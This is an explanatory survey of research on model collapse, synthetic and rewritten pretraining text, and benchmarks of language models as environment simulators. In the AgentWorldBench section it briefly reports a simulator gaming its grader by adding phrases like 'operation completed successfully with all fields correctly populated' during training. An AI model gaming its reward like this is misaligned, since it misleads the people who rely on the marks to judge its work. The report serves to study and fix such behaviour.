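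The theorem assumes that the true relationship is linear, so the model can represent it exactly. It also assumes that the noise is independent and equally large in every generation, that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that each generation adds the same number of examples. Real developers also can't train on all the data that accumulates. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, report that the loss seems to stabilise when each model trains on a fixed-size sample of the growing pool, but nobody had proved this at the time.

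### When synthetic data has a consistent error

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion: even 1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. They too studied linear regression, but they mixed natural examples with synthetic ones from a source whose weights are wrong by a fixed amount. For a large training set,

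test error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

where n is now the total number of examples, p is the synthetic share and c² measures how wrong the source is. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second does not. With σ² = 1, d = 100 and a very poor source (c² = 1), a synthetic share of 10% sets a floor of 0.01, which equals the first term at 10,000 examples. A share of 1% sets a floor of 0.0001, which matters only at around a million examples.

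This is compatible with the bounded error that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, because the error stops falling in both cases. Dohmatob and colleagues call this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues describe it as avoiding collapse. The fixed error is also a strong assumption. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, which would include natural text from the wrong kind of source. Their language experiments used GPT-2 models on BabiStories, another set of machine-written children's stories. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the fall in loss, and they expected the loss to level off eventually.

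### Fresh data and verifiers

The decline can also stop if each generation includes some fresh natural data. In the Gaussian example, if 10 of every 100 readings come from the real balance, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its original value. With one real reading in 100, it settles at about 66%. But a few fresh samples seldom bring back rare cases. With 10 fresh diary entries per generation, a rye cake would reappear about once in 100 generations.

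Researchers are still trying to establish how much human data is enough to prevent collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) takes as established that sufficient human data prevents it and that small, fixed proportions can fail to, and looks for a provable bound on the amount needed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) takes the pessimistic view that collapse is inevitable without real data and that even a small share of synthetic data can cause it. The second claim is true if collapse means any increase in error, but not if it means error that grows without limit.

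A verifier that rejects bad samples before the next model trains on them is another source of outside information. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) identifies conditions under which retraining a linear regression model on verified samples improves it. The outcome depends on the number of samples, how strict the verifier is and whether it is biased. A bad verifier can also cause collapse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) considers organisations that have little data and judge synthetic samples by their own narrow collection. The verifier keeps samples that resemble that collection, so diversity shrinks towards collapse at a power-law rate.

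### Machine-written text on the web

The web accumulates data, so it is closer to the second kind of experiment than the first, but its synthetic share is growing. Estimates of that share vary widely. Visokay and colleagues put it at about 24% overall for August 2026, with 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. Their estimate was 29.5% for .com sites but only about 6% for .gov and .edu sites. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026. That study counted the pages that a single detector flagged, without the error correction that Visokay and colleagues used, which may explain much of the gap.

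The share is higher among new pages. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew Research Center estimate that it is over a third for pages published since ChatGPT's release, although Pew notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports a count by the firm Graphite, which found roughly equal numbers of new machine-written and human-written articles since November 2024. A study by Jonas Dolezal and colleagues, summarised in FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026), also offers some evidence of lost variety. It found that more AI text was associated with less diversity of meaning and a more positive tone.

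Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a 2024 account of how the company built a large web dataset, includes the most direct test of how AI text on the web affects new models. The company trained 192 models of 1.8 billion parameters, two for each web crawl, on 27 billion tokens apiece. Phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", became much more common in crawls after early 2023, yet models trained on the latest crawls performed well. Hugging Face concluded that synthetic text did not drastically harm small models and might even help them, but it was unsure about much larger training runs. The test also came before most of the growth in AI text online. Visokay and colleagues estimate that only 7.0% of .com pages contained AI text in early 2024.

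### Rare cases and a single round

The best-supported finding in research on model collapse is that rare cases disappear, which can happen even when average error is under control. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces, adding each generation's output to the originals. The error rose slowly, and the generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories largely disappeared. The models could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, but seldom generated them otherwise. Schaeffer and colleagues consider catastrophic collapse unlikely for large commercial models, but they expect some rare data to disappear, which would often harm minority groups most. A developer who needs a model to handle rare diseases or unusual road accidents therefore can't rely on a generator to supply them in the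 right proportions.

A single round of synthetic data can help or harm a model, depending on what the generator learned from and how accurate it is. Suppose a regression model with 100 inputs trains on 1,000 natural examples and has an error of about 0.10. A developer then adds 1,000 synthetic examples from a generator whose error is also 0.10. If the generator learned from the same 1,000 natural examples, the model's error rises by a quarter to 0.125, according to the result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues. If it learned from separate data, the error falls to 0.05 + 0.5² × 0.10 = 0.075, according to the formula of Dohmatob and colleagues. Under the same formula, a much worse generator, with an error of 1, would raise the model's error to 0.30.

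In most collapse experiments, the generator has no information beyond the data it is extending, and nobody checks its output. Developers usually generate text with a model trained on far more than the documents at hand, and they often filter the results. For them, the effect of a single round depends on what information the generator has that the training set lacks, and on how often the generator is wrong.

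## Experiments that replace natural text with generated text

Most developers use a single round of synthetic data. Researchers can measure its effect directly by training many models from scratch on different mixtures of natural and generated text, then comparing their losses on text written by people. In these experiments, a moderate share of generated text usually lowers the loss, sometimes by a lot. But researchers disagree about how much generated text can help when the supply of natural text is fixed, and two studies from 2026 give nearly opposite forecasts for large models.

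### Rewriting pages and writing textbooks

Developers have two main ways to generate text for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They can have a language model rewrite an existing web page, perhaps as an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers, or they can give it only a topic and ask for a textbook chapter. A rewrite takes most of its facts from the page, so a small model can produce it. A textbook chapter takes its facts from the parameters of the model that writes it, so it has the same errors and gaps as that model.

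Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared two methods of generating training text by training more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model either rewrote pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, or wrote textbook chapters on keywords from those pages. Training on rewrites alone was no better than training on the natural pages, and training on textbooks alone was clearly worse. Mixtures of generated and natural text did best. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewrites and two-thirds natural text reached a given loss 5 to 10 times as fast as models trained on natural text alone.

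In a finer search over ten proportions, the best share of encyclopedia-style rewrites was about 30% at every scale tested. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% for small models and datasets towards 30% for larger ones. For textbooks, it was often below 5% at small scales. A mixture with one-third textbook text did better than natural text only after about 20 billion tokens, and its advantage appeared to shrink as models grew. Kang and colleagues think the textbook results fit the predictions of research on model collapse, but they found no such decline with rewrites.

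Their natural text was unfiltered, so some of the gain may come from cleaning up bad pages, which a good filter could also do. The generator's knowledge seems to have mattered less. Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter model were more useful than those by a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one and did worse on encyclopedia-style text. If rewrites worked mainly by passing on the generator's knowledge, the largest generator should have helped most.

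DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports larger gains from its rewriting method, BeyondWeb, in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025). It trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens and evaluated them on 14 tests. The model trained with BeyondWeb text averaged 63.7%, compared with 56.6% for one trained on web text and 58.6% for one trained partly on Cosmopedia, a public collection of generated textbooks, blog posts and stories. The BeyondWeb model matched the web model's final score after 23 billion tokens. However, DatologyAI rewrote pages that it had selected for quality, while the web text had minimal curation, so some of the gain over the web model comes from selection rather than rewriting.

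The company's smaller experiments, which used models of 1 billion parameters and a budget of 20 billion tokens, better separate the causes. Models trained twice on the same 10 billion natural tokens averaged 45.5%. Replacing the second pass with 10 billion new natural tokens raised the score to 46.2%. Replacing it with plain summaries of the same pages gave 46.7%, close to the 47.1% from Cosmopedia, so much of the benefit of generated textbooks may come from packing more information into each token. BeyondWeb gave 50.4%.

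DatologyAI concludes that well-designed synthetic data can break through the "data wall". The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the rewriting model had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, and a developer who has already used all the available text can't get a rewriter trained on more. The company acknowledges this problem for a simpler method it tried, in which a model wrote continuations of half-documents, and the problem applies to the rewrites too.

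Generated text also has diminishing returns. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, built a system called SynthLLM, which extracts concepts from mathematical web pages, combines concepts from different pages into new questions and has a language model answer them. They continued the training of existing models on up to 4.5 billion tokens of this material and measured the error rate on a standard set of mathematics problems. The results followed the curve

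error = B/(Dₗ + D^β) + E

where D is the number of synthetic tokens and Dₗ represents what the model had already learned about the task. The curves accurately forecast the largest runs, in which models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters solved 60.0% and 71.3% of the problems.

The experiments show that returns diminish in a regular way up to 4.5 billion tokens. Extended further, the curves flatten at around 300 billion tokens, where both models would solve about 81%, but that is 67 times as much data as in the largest run. This plateau is a rough guess, both because it lies so far beyond the data and because the same curves put the smaller model ahead of the larger one by a trillion tokens, at 83.1% to 82.6%, which is hard to believe.

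### What a derived token is worth

Qin and colleagues (a different Qin, whose constants gave the 600-million-parameter model its loss of 2.71 on 12 billion fresh tokens) put rewriting and repetition on a common scale. They add the derived tokens, D′, to the standard scaling law, but count each one as only a fraction η of a fresh token:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β

If η is 1, a derived token is as good as a fresh one, and if η is 0, it is worthless. The researchers trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and worked out which value of η would explain each loss. It fell as the derived tokens accumulated. With r = D′/D, the ratio of derived to fresh tokens, the best simple description was

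η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

The first few derived tokens are worth almost as much as fresh ones. As their number grows, their total value, ηD′, approaches R* × D, so the effective amount of data can never exceed D(1 + R*). If R* is 2, for example, a corpus and its derived tokens together are worth at most as much as a fresh corpus three times the original's size.

R* itself depends on the model and the data:

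R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

The fitted values are ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41 for repetition, and 30.50, −1.52 and −1.30 for rewriting. Since the exponents are negative, R* falls as models grow and as they get more fresh text per parameter. This is plausible, because a larger model probably learns more from a text the first time and has less left to learn from later versions. The exponents for rewriting are much more negative, so the value of rewriting falls faster.

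In the 600-million-parameter example, R* is about 4 for repetition and 0.7 for rewriting, which gives these losses:

| Derived tokens | η, repetition | Loss, repetition | η, rewriting | Loss, rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 2.71 | – | 2.71 |
| 12 billion | 0.88 | 2.54 | 0.54 | 2.59 |
| 48 billion | 0.63 | 2.42 | 0.18 | 2.56 |
| unlimited | approaches 0 | 2.36 | approaches 0 | 2.56 |

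Repeating the 12 billion tokens once is nearly as good as adding 12 billion fresh tokens, which would lower the loss to 2.53. Repeating them without limit is equivalent to training on about 60 billion fresh tokens. Rewriting them without limit is equivalent to training on only 21 billion, and most of that gain comes from the first set of rewrites.

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion fresh tokens, again 20 per parameter, R* falls to about 1.5 for repetition and 0.03 for rewriting. At that size, unlimited rewrites would help as much as about 4 billion more fresh tokens. Qin and colleagues conclude that rewriting helps mainly small models with little data and becomes ineffective from about 7 billion parameters.

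That forecast extends the formula to models 12 times as large as any the researchers trained. They tested its extrapolation by fitting it to models of 14 million and 30 million parameters and predicting the losses of larger ones. The typical error was about 8%. At a loss of 2.5, that is 0.2, which is as large as the gap between the two floors in the table. Because the formula keeps η between 0 and 1, it can't represent derived tokens that do harm or rewrites that are more useful than fresh text. All the rewrites came from one 1.7-billion-parameter model, SmolLM2.

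### Getting more from the same text

A model that trains on the same passages too many times starts to memorise them and gets worse at predicting new ones. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text to find out how low the loss could go with unlimited computing power. With the usual training settings, the best loss was 3.75, and more passes or more parameters eventually raised the loss.

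They then strengthened weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so makes it harder for a model to memorise individual passages. The best setting was up to 30 times the usual one. With it, the loss fell steadily as models grew, and the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43. Kim and colleagues lowered the loss further with ensembles, training several models on the same text with different random starting points and orderings, then averaging their predictions. They estimate that an ensemble of unlimited models of unlimited size would reach 3.17, a loss for which the usual method would need about five times as much text. The best ensemble they trained, of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, matched the loss of the usual method given 3.75 times as much text.

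Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also compressed one into a single model. Eight 300-million-parameter models together generated text without a prompt, and the researchers trained a new model of the same size on this text and the original 200 million tokens. It reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained only on the original text. When just one 300-million-parameter model generated the text, a new model of the same size still outperformed it. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the generator had not learned everything it could have from the original text.

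These datasets are tiny by commercial standards. Kim and colleagues repeated the main comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that the advantage would persist with more. In a test closer to practice, they continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, each trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion tokens with standard settings. Any claim that generated text overcomes a shortage of data therefore needs a comparison with well-tuned training on repeated natural text, which few studies provide.

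### A scaling law for mixtures

Nicholas Roberts, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues take a more favourable view of rewriting in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*. They ask what share of the training text, R, should consist of rewrites, given that writing them takes computing power. Their law is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

Here D counts all training tokens, natural and rewritten, and T is the stock of natural tokens. The last term is a penalty for repeating natural text:

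F = P × (1 − R)^s × ((1 − R)D/T − 1)

It applies only after the model has trained on all the available natural text once. The fraction (1 − R)D/T is the number of passes through that text, and P and s are fitted constants.

The most important term is E(R), the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ log(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ log(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R)

The derivation divides the test text into a part of size λₙ that natural training text covers better and a part of size λₛ that rewrites cover better. The constant ρₙ measures how thinly rewrites cover the first part compared with natural text, and ρₛ measures how thinly natural text covers the second part compared with rewrites. Adding rewrites improves predictions on the second part and worsens them on the first, so the best share of rewrites can lie between zero and one. If the test text resembles the natural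 training text in every respect, the second part is empty and the best share is zero.

The loss is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte (roughly one character) of the test text using the model's predictions. In the main fit, the remaining loss is 0.806 with no rewrites, 0.723 with 33% rewrites and 0.790 with only rewrites.

The total computing cost is

C = 6ND + 4NᵣRD

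where Nᵣ is the number of parameters in the rewriter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Rewriting takes two per parameter to read each token of the original and two to write each token of the new version. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the best model has about 550 million parameters, and having a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter produce a token costs twice as much as training on it. For a 22-billion-parameter model the same rewriting costs only 5% as much as training.

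Roberts and colleagues first assumed an unlimited supply of natural text. They used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and rewrites of it by SmolLM2. They tested on Paloma, which covers 16 sources from Wikipedia to internet forums. The estimated best share of rewrites rose from under 10% with a budget of 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to 32% with 10²². It rose because rewriting takes relatively less compute at larger budgets, since the law assumes that the best share would be the same at every scale if rewriting took no compute.

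They then trained models of 22 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens, using 33 times as much computation as the largest run used to fit the law. The model trained on 32% rewrites had a loss of 0.983, within 1.1% of the forecast, compared with 1.061 for the model trained on natural text alone. It also had a lower loss than its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources, with about a tenth of the rewriter's training computation.

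| Test text | Natural text only | 32% rewrites | The rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| RedPajama (a mixed collection) | 0.946 | 0.775 | 0.737 |
| Computer code | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
| Average of all 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

Code, RedPajama and five social-media sources account for 90% of the gain, with a third coming from code alone. FineWeb-Edu contains little code, but SmolLM2 had trained on large collections of it. The rewrites made almost no difference on ordinary web pages. Beating the rewriter is also less impressive than it sounds, because the model trained only on natural text already did so on six sources, and the rewriter had lost some skill at predicting web text when its developers trained it to follow instructions. The version from before that training beats the mixed model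 on 13 of the 16 sources.

### A rewriter trained on the same text

A second set of experiments is more relevant to a real shortage, because the rewriter was trained on almost no outside data. Roberts and colleagues limited natural text to 5 billion tokens. For each model of 550 million to 3 billion parameters, they trained a rewriter of the same size on a single pass over those tokens. They then used 4,000 examples from a much stronger model, about 7 million tokens in all, to teach it to follow rewriting instructions. The rewriter repeatedly rewrote the 5 billion tokens as mathematical explanations, tables, tutorials and lists of questions and answers.

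Training on natural text alone made the models worse after about three passes. With a budget equal to 24 passes, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 1.241 bits per byte on natural text at its best point but finished at 1.512. With 71% rewrites, it reached about 1.16. In that mixture, it still saw the natural text nearly five times, alongside about 58 billion tokens of rewrites. At every model size, some mixture beat the best result from natural text alone.

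Since the rewriter had learned nearly everything from the same 5 billion tokens, most of this gain must come from using the text better. Varied versions probably let a model keep training without memorising particular wordings. The small amount of outside help could also matter. Giving a 1-billion-parameter rewriter SmolLM2's much more extensive instruction training lowered the loss by a further 0.046 on average. As before, the gain was concentrated on kinds of text that the natural training data covered poorly, with code and RedPajama accounting for 80% of it.

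The benefit also varied by task. Mixtures improved predictions of mathematical solutions and code at every budget. On general-knowledge questions, the 3-billion-parameter model did better without rewrites until its budget exceeded six passes, and the 550-million-parameter model did better without them at all but one of the eight budgets.

### Why the forecasts differ

Roberts and colleagues present their 22-billion-parameter run as evidence against the forecast by Qin and colleagues that rewriting stops helping at about 7 billion, but the two studies measure different things. Qin and colleagues add rewrites to a fixed stock of natural text and measure how many fresh tokens the rewrites are worth. Roberts and colleagues had unlimited natural text and used rewrites in place of available fresh tokens. Their model's lower loss means the rewrites were more useful than additional pages from FineWeb-Edu,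 a result that the formula with η doesn't allow.

The test text explains much of this. Both studies used SmolLM2 as a rewriter, but Qin and colleagues tested their models on held-out documents from the collection they had trained on. The law by Roberts and colleagues implies that rewrites can't improve on unlimited fresh text in such a test. Their own results are consistent with this, since the best share stayed at zero for C4 and Wikipedia. The best share also depends on the training text. With DCLM, a stronger web collection, it fell to about 8% and the gain shrank from 0.083 to 0.006 bits per byte. So the share of around 30% that Kang and colleagues also found doesn't hold in general.

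The experiments with 5 billion tokens are a closer comparison, and their forecasts differ less than the headline numbers suggest. The 3-billion-parameter model had only 1.7 natural tokens per parameter, for which the formula by Qin and colleagues gives an R* of about 3.9 for rewriting and 5.9 for repetition. It therefore predicts that rewriting would help a great deal, but less than repetition. Roberts and colleagues found that mixtures did better than repetition, partly because their models deteriorated so soon on repeated text. They scaled up their training settings from a search on a small model and did not retune them for repetition. Kim and colleagues found that the right settings matter a great deal when text repeats, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

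Qin and colleagues have the better evidence on how quickly derived tokens lose value because they measured it across a wide range of data budgets, though only for models of up to 600 million parameters. Roberts and colleagues show that rewrites can help a far larger model when the rewrites add kinds of text missing from its corpus, and that models of up to 3 billion parameters can benefit from rewrites of their own training data. Neither study shows what would happen to a large commercial model that had used up a broad, well-filtered stock of text and had no stronger model to rewrite it.

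### What developers have disclosed

Developers already train models on large amounts of synthetic text. Nearly half of the K2 Team's training data was synthetic, and the American company Arcee has also disclosed its methods in some detail. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee's models. About 6.5 trillion were rewritten web text, 1 trillion were multilingual and 800 billion were code. The largest model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion, so if all the generated text went into that mix, it made up about 40% of it.

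The largest laboratories' practices are known mostly from second-hand reports. In 2025, DatologyAI listed Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers reported substantial use of rewriting or meaningful gains from it. DatologyAI gave no amounts, and it has a commercial interest in the method. *It's All Training* (2026), by the company PleIAs and several universities, adds recent models from MiniMax and NVIDIA to the list. Rewriting is evidently common, but that doesn't show it can replace natural text, because in most of these cases the developer still had natural text to mix with it, and often a stronger model to do the rewriting.

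### Lower loss and new facts

A lower loss on web text does not show that a model has learned new facts about the world. At 1.061 bits per byte, a sentence of 100 characters takes 106 bits to encode, and at 0.983 it takes 98. Knowing one more figure could explain this 8-bit difference, since naming one of 1,000 equally likely numbers takes about 10 bits, but so could slightly better guesses about punctuation, headings and word order. Rewriting changes such features a great deal. For example, DatologyAI estimates that less than 2.7% of web text is conversational, while many rewrites consist of questions and answers, the form that many tests take.

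The 22-billion-parameter models show that lower loss doesn't always mean more knowledge. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the model trained on half rewrites gave the correct answers higher probability than the model trained on natural text, with a loss of 0.809 instead of 0.850. But its accuracy was no higher, at 44.4% compared with 44.9%. BeyondWeb raised MMLU scores from 36.0% to 40.6% for models of 8 billion parameters, but its source pages were better and its rewriter had been trained on much more text than the models that learned from its rewrites.

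A rewriter can also add details that its source does not contain. In one example from Roberts and colleagues, SmolLM2 rewrote a web page about NEPAD, an African development programme, and wrote that five countries' leaders had created it in 1999, a date the page does not give. The year may have come from SmolLM2's training data or been invented, and a model trained on the rewrite cannot distinguish between the two. The researchers also found arithmetic mistakes and a contradiction of the source among the rewrites they published, but they did not measure how common such errors are.

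PleIAs and its partners trained models on synthetic text alone, which made the dependence on sources unusually easy to see. They started with 58,698 Wikipedia articles and a few thousand other documents, about 80 million tokens, and generated almost 80 billion tokens from them. A 600-million-parameter model trained on this text scored 11 to 17 percentage points higher than identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational documents, even after those models had received extra training in answering questions. It also came within 5 points of Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on far more text. According to *It's All Training*, the models trained on synthetic text recalled facts from the source articles better than comparable models did, but they fell well behind on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, which the researchers attribute to the limited set of sources.

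## Tests of whether language models predict what an environment does next

To test whether a language model can predict what an environment does next, researchers give it the history of an interaction, add one more action and have it predict the response. They also carry out the action in the real environment and compare the two responses. Loss on web text is a poor guide to whether a model could replace a real environment, because it mixes knowledge of the world with knowledge of wording. Small models can become almost perfect at predicting a simple environment after training on thousands of real episodes from it. General-purpose models without such training make many more mistakes, especially when they have to keep track of many changing values, and their wrong answers often look right.

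### An example: checking a one-time password

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models in *EnvSimBench*. In one item, a login program receives a request to check a one-time password. It replies with a short message and changes five values in three parts of its database: it records that the check succeeded, notes the time, updates the record of the attempt, marks the password as used and updates the login session. The request does not list these changes, so the model has to work them out from the program's code, which the researchers supplied along with the full contents of the database before the request.

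Six of the seven models predicted the right message, but none predicted all five changes correctly. Three models identified the same three changes and missed the other two. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 predicted no changes. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 identified all five but failed because its time was 34 seconds off.

No model could have worked out the exact time, because neither the code nor the database determines when the program will run. In the terms used earlier, the time was an unmeasured fact, while the other four values were computable.

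A test can give the model the full state of the environment, as in this example, or only the history, from which the model has to reconstruct the state. It can require an exact match or give credit for plausible answers. A score of 50% on one test may therefore represent better simulation than 60% on another.

### From text games to trained simulators

Wang, Todd and colleagues made the first measurements of this kind in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024), using text games, in which a program describes a scene and the player types commands. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, their test contained 76,369 changes from one state to the next, and GPT-4 correctly predicted 59.9% of the non-trivial ones. At that rate, the chance of getting ten such predictions right in a row is 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They concluded that GPT-4 was "still an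 unreliable world simulator".

GPT-4 had to rely on its general training and a prompt. In *From Word to World* (December 2025), Li, Wang and colleagues instead trained models on data from five text environments. For four of them, they recorded the actions of an agent based on GPT-4o and the environment's responses. For the fifth, StableToolBench, they used a public dataset of single actions and responses. They then trained two small models, of 7 billion and 8 billion parameters, to predict the responses. The table gives the percentage of predictions that exactly matched the real responses. The middle column shows the best result from seven general-purpose models that saw three examples in their prompt, and the last column shows the result from the better of the two trained models.

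| Environment | General-purpose model | Trained small model |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld (simple science experiments) | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | 0.0 | 49.3 |

The near-perfect scores come from ALFWorld and SciWorld, the two environments with the simplest conditions. Household games follow fixed rules, and the researchers gave the simulator a full description of each environment's starting state, including hidden facts such as what was inside a closed drawer. In the other environments, the simulator had to infer or guess such facts. The TextWorld figure understates the simulator's accuracy because the game can describe the same state in several ways and only one wording counted as correct.

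High fidelity also required a lot of real data. The researchers collected 40,000 episodes from each of the three games and 70,000 from WebShop. Accuracy in the games stopped improving at around 20,000 episodes, and models of 1.5 billion parameters were large enough. Accuracy in WebShop kept rising up to about 70,000 episodes, and on StableToolBench it was still rising at 160,000 examples. Simulators seem to need more real data for more varied environments.

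Li, Wang and colleagues also tested whole episodes. An agent completed a task inside the simulator, and the researchers replayed its actions in the real environment. They defined consistency as the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it worked in the real environment from the start. For the simulator based on Qwen2.5, consistency averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 and 0.92 in the other two games, and 0.67 in WebShop. The simulator based on Llama 3.1 reached 0.76 in WebShop. An agent based on GPT-4o, for instance, completed 29% of shopping tasks in the real environment, but only 17% of its episodes from the Qwen simulator worked when replayed there.

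The simulated shop went wrong mainly in its search results. A model can learn how online shops work in general, but it can't infer from that which products a particular shop sells. Starting the simulation from real search results raised consistency with the GPT-4o agent from 56% to nearly 100%, because those few real observations supplied the missing product information.

Consistency is a looser standard than exact prediction. It is a ratio of two success rates, so a simulator can get many details wrong and still score well if the errors don't affect the outcome. The ratio sometimes exceeded 1, because replayed episodes succeeded more often than the agent's own attempts in the real environment.

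A simulator's reliability also depends on which agent is acting. A simulator trained only on episodes from GPT-4o was less reliable for a weaker agent, GPT-4o-mini, which took actions that GPT-4o seldom took. Its consistency in SciWorld was 0.49, and this rose to 0.81 when the same number of training episodes came from four different agents. This matters for training because an agent that is still learning makes many mistakes that an expert agent's episodes don't contain.

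### When one action changes several things

EnvSimBench, which appeared in May 2026, tests general-purpose models on 400 items from 167 small software environments, such as systems for managing funds or reservations. The model receives the complete state and the relevant code, so it needs neither memory nor outside knowledge. It has to predict the message the program returns and every change to the stored data.

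The seven models predicted the resulting state correctly 99–100% of the time when an action changed nothing, but only 10–23% of the time when it changed something. Accuracy fell sharply as more values changed. In a larger set of 1,300 items, it was 53–81% with one change, 22–39% with two and 1–6% with five. Liu and colleagues call this the "state-change cliff". When the models were allowed to reason before answering, their accuracy on actions with changes in the original set was still only 19–25%.

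An item's difficulty depends on more than the number of changes. Accuracy partly recovered on items with seven changes, and several models correctly predicted the result of blocking ten consecutive dates in a booking calendar. That action repeats one simple change ten times, whereas the password check requires five different changes.

Some items also contain values that nobody could predict. On items with three or more changes, 23–28% of failures involved a clock time or another value that the program generates as it runs. Counting all of these failures as successes would raise the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on those items from 18% to about 37%, so most of its errors would remain.

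Many of the other errors came from general knowledge that didn't apply. One request added three wildlife observations to a database. The real program accepted them all, but four models predicted that it would reject them. Three of the predictions called latitudes such as 38.75 invalid, and the fourth reported duplicates within one minute, although the observations were more than 11 days apart. Databases often check for bad coordinates and duplicates, but this one had no such rules in its code. The models described a plausible database instead of the actual one, which is simulation only in the weaker of the two senses introduced earlier.

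An agent would often have no way to notice these failures. For four of the models, 50–64% of the failures with three or more changes came with exactly the right message, so the agent would read that its action had succeeded, continue, and encounter the consequences several steps later.

Training on this task helped somewhat. Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on other environments of the same kind, and it predicted 45.3% of all states correctly, compared with 42.3% for the best of the much larger general models. Its accuracy was 80% for states with one change but only 2% for states with five.

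### Giving credit for plausible answers

In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen Team released a family of simulators and a test for them, AgentWorldBench. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes 2,170 test items taken from real sessions in which advanced AI agents used search engines, command-line terminals, programming tools, phones, websites, desktop computers and other software tools. Another language model, GPT-5.2, compares each predicted response with the real one and marks it from 1 to 5 for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The average mark is converted to a score out of 100.

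The marking is deliberately lenient about details that no simulator could reproduce. The output of a calculation has to match exactly, but if a program prints the process ID 18204, a prediction of 42731 is just as good. The version number of software already on the machine only has to be plausible. This leniency avoids the problem of the unknowable clock time in EnvSimBench, but it also prevents a score of 60 from being read as 60% of predictions correct.

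Web search was the hardest domain, with a best score of 37.8, compared with 70.1 for calls to software tools, 68.5 for programming and 59.2 for terminals. Search results depend on what is on the web that day, and the session history contains very little of that content. A terminal's response depends mostly on files and commands that have already appeared in the session. Training the simulators raised factual accuracy more than any of the other four marks, but it was still the lowest of the five.

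Another result suggests that a model can score better on search without learning more about the web. The Qwen Team trained one model with reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone, and its search score rose from 20.2 to 32.0. Terminal sessions contain little information about the web pages in the search test, so the model was probably making better use of facts it already had, or giving its answers a more realistic form. The team instead takes the increase as evidence that the model gained general knowledge of how environments respond.

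Overall, the largest Qwen simulator, with 397 billion parameters, came first with 58.7. GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 without special training as a simulator. The Qwen Team also tried two other language models as judges, and all three judges ranked the simulators in nearly the same order. But the team had also used the same five marks as the main reward when training its simulators. During that training, a model learned to raise its marks by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which the team then took steps to prevent.

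### Exact answers after long histories

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, October 2026) is much stricter. It tested 20 models on 1,632 items from software, business systems, games, mathematics and science, and customer-service dialogues. The model sees the history of a session and a final action, but not the underlying state, and predicts the response. The researchers obtained the correct response by running the action. A prediction fails if any value in it is wrong, but differences such as field order don't count. A language model judges only the answers that fixed rules can't settle.

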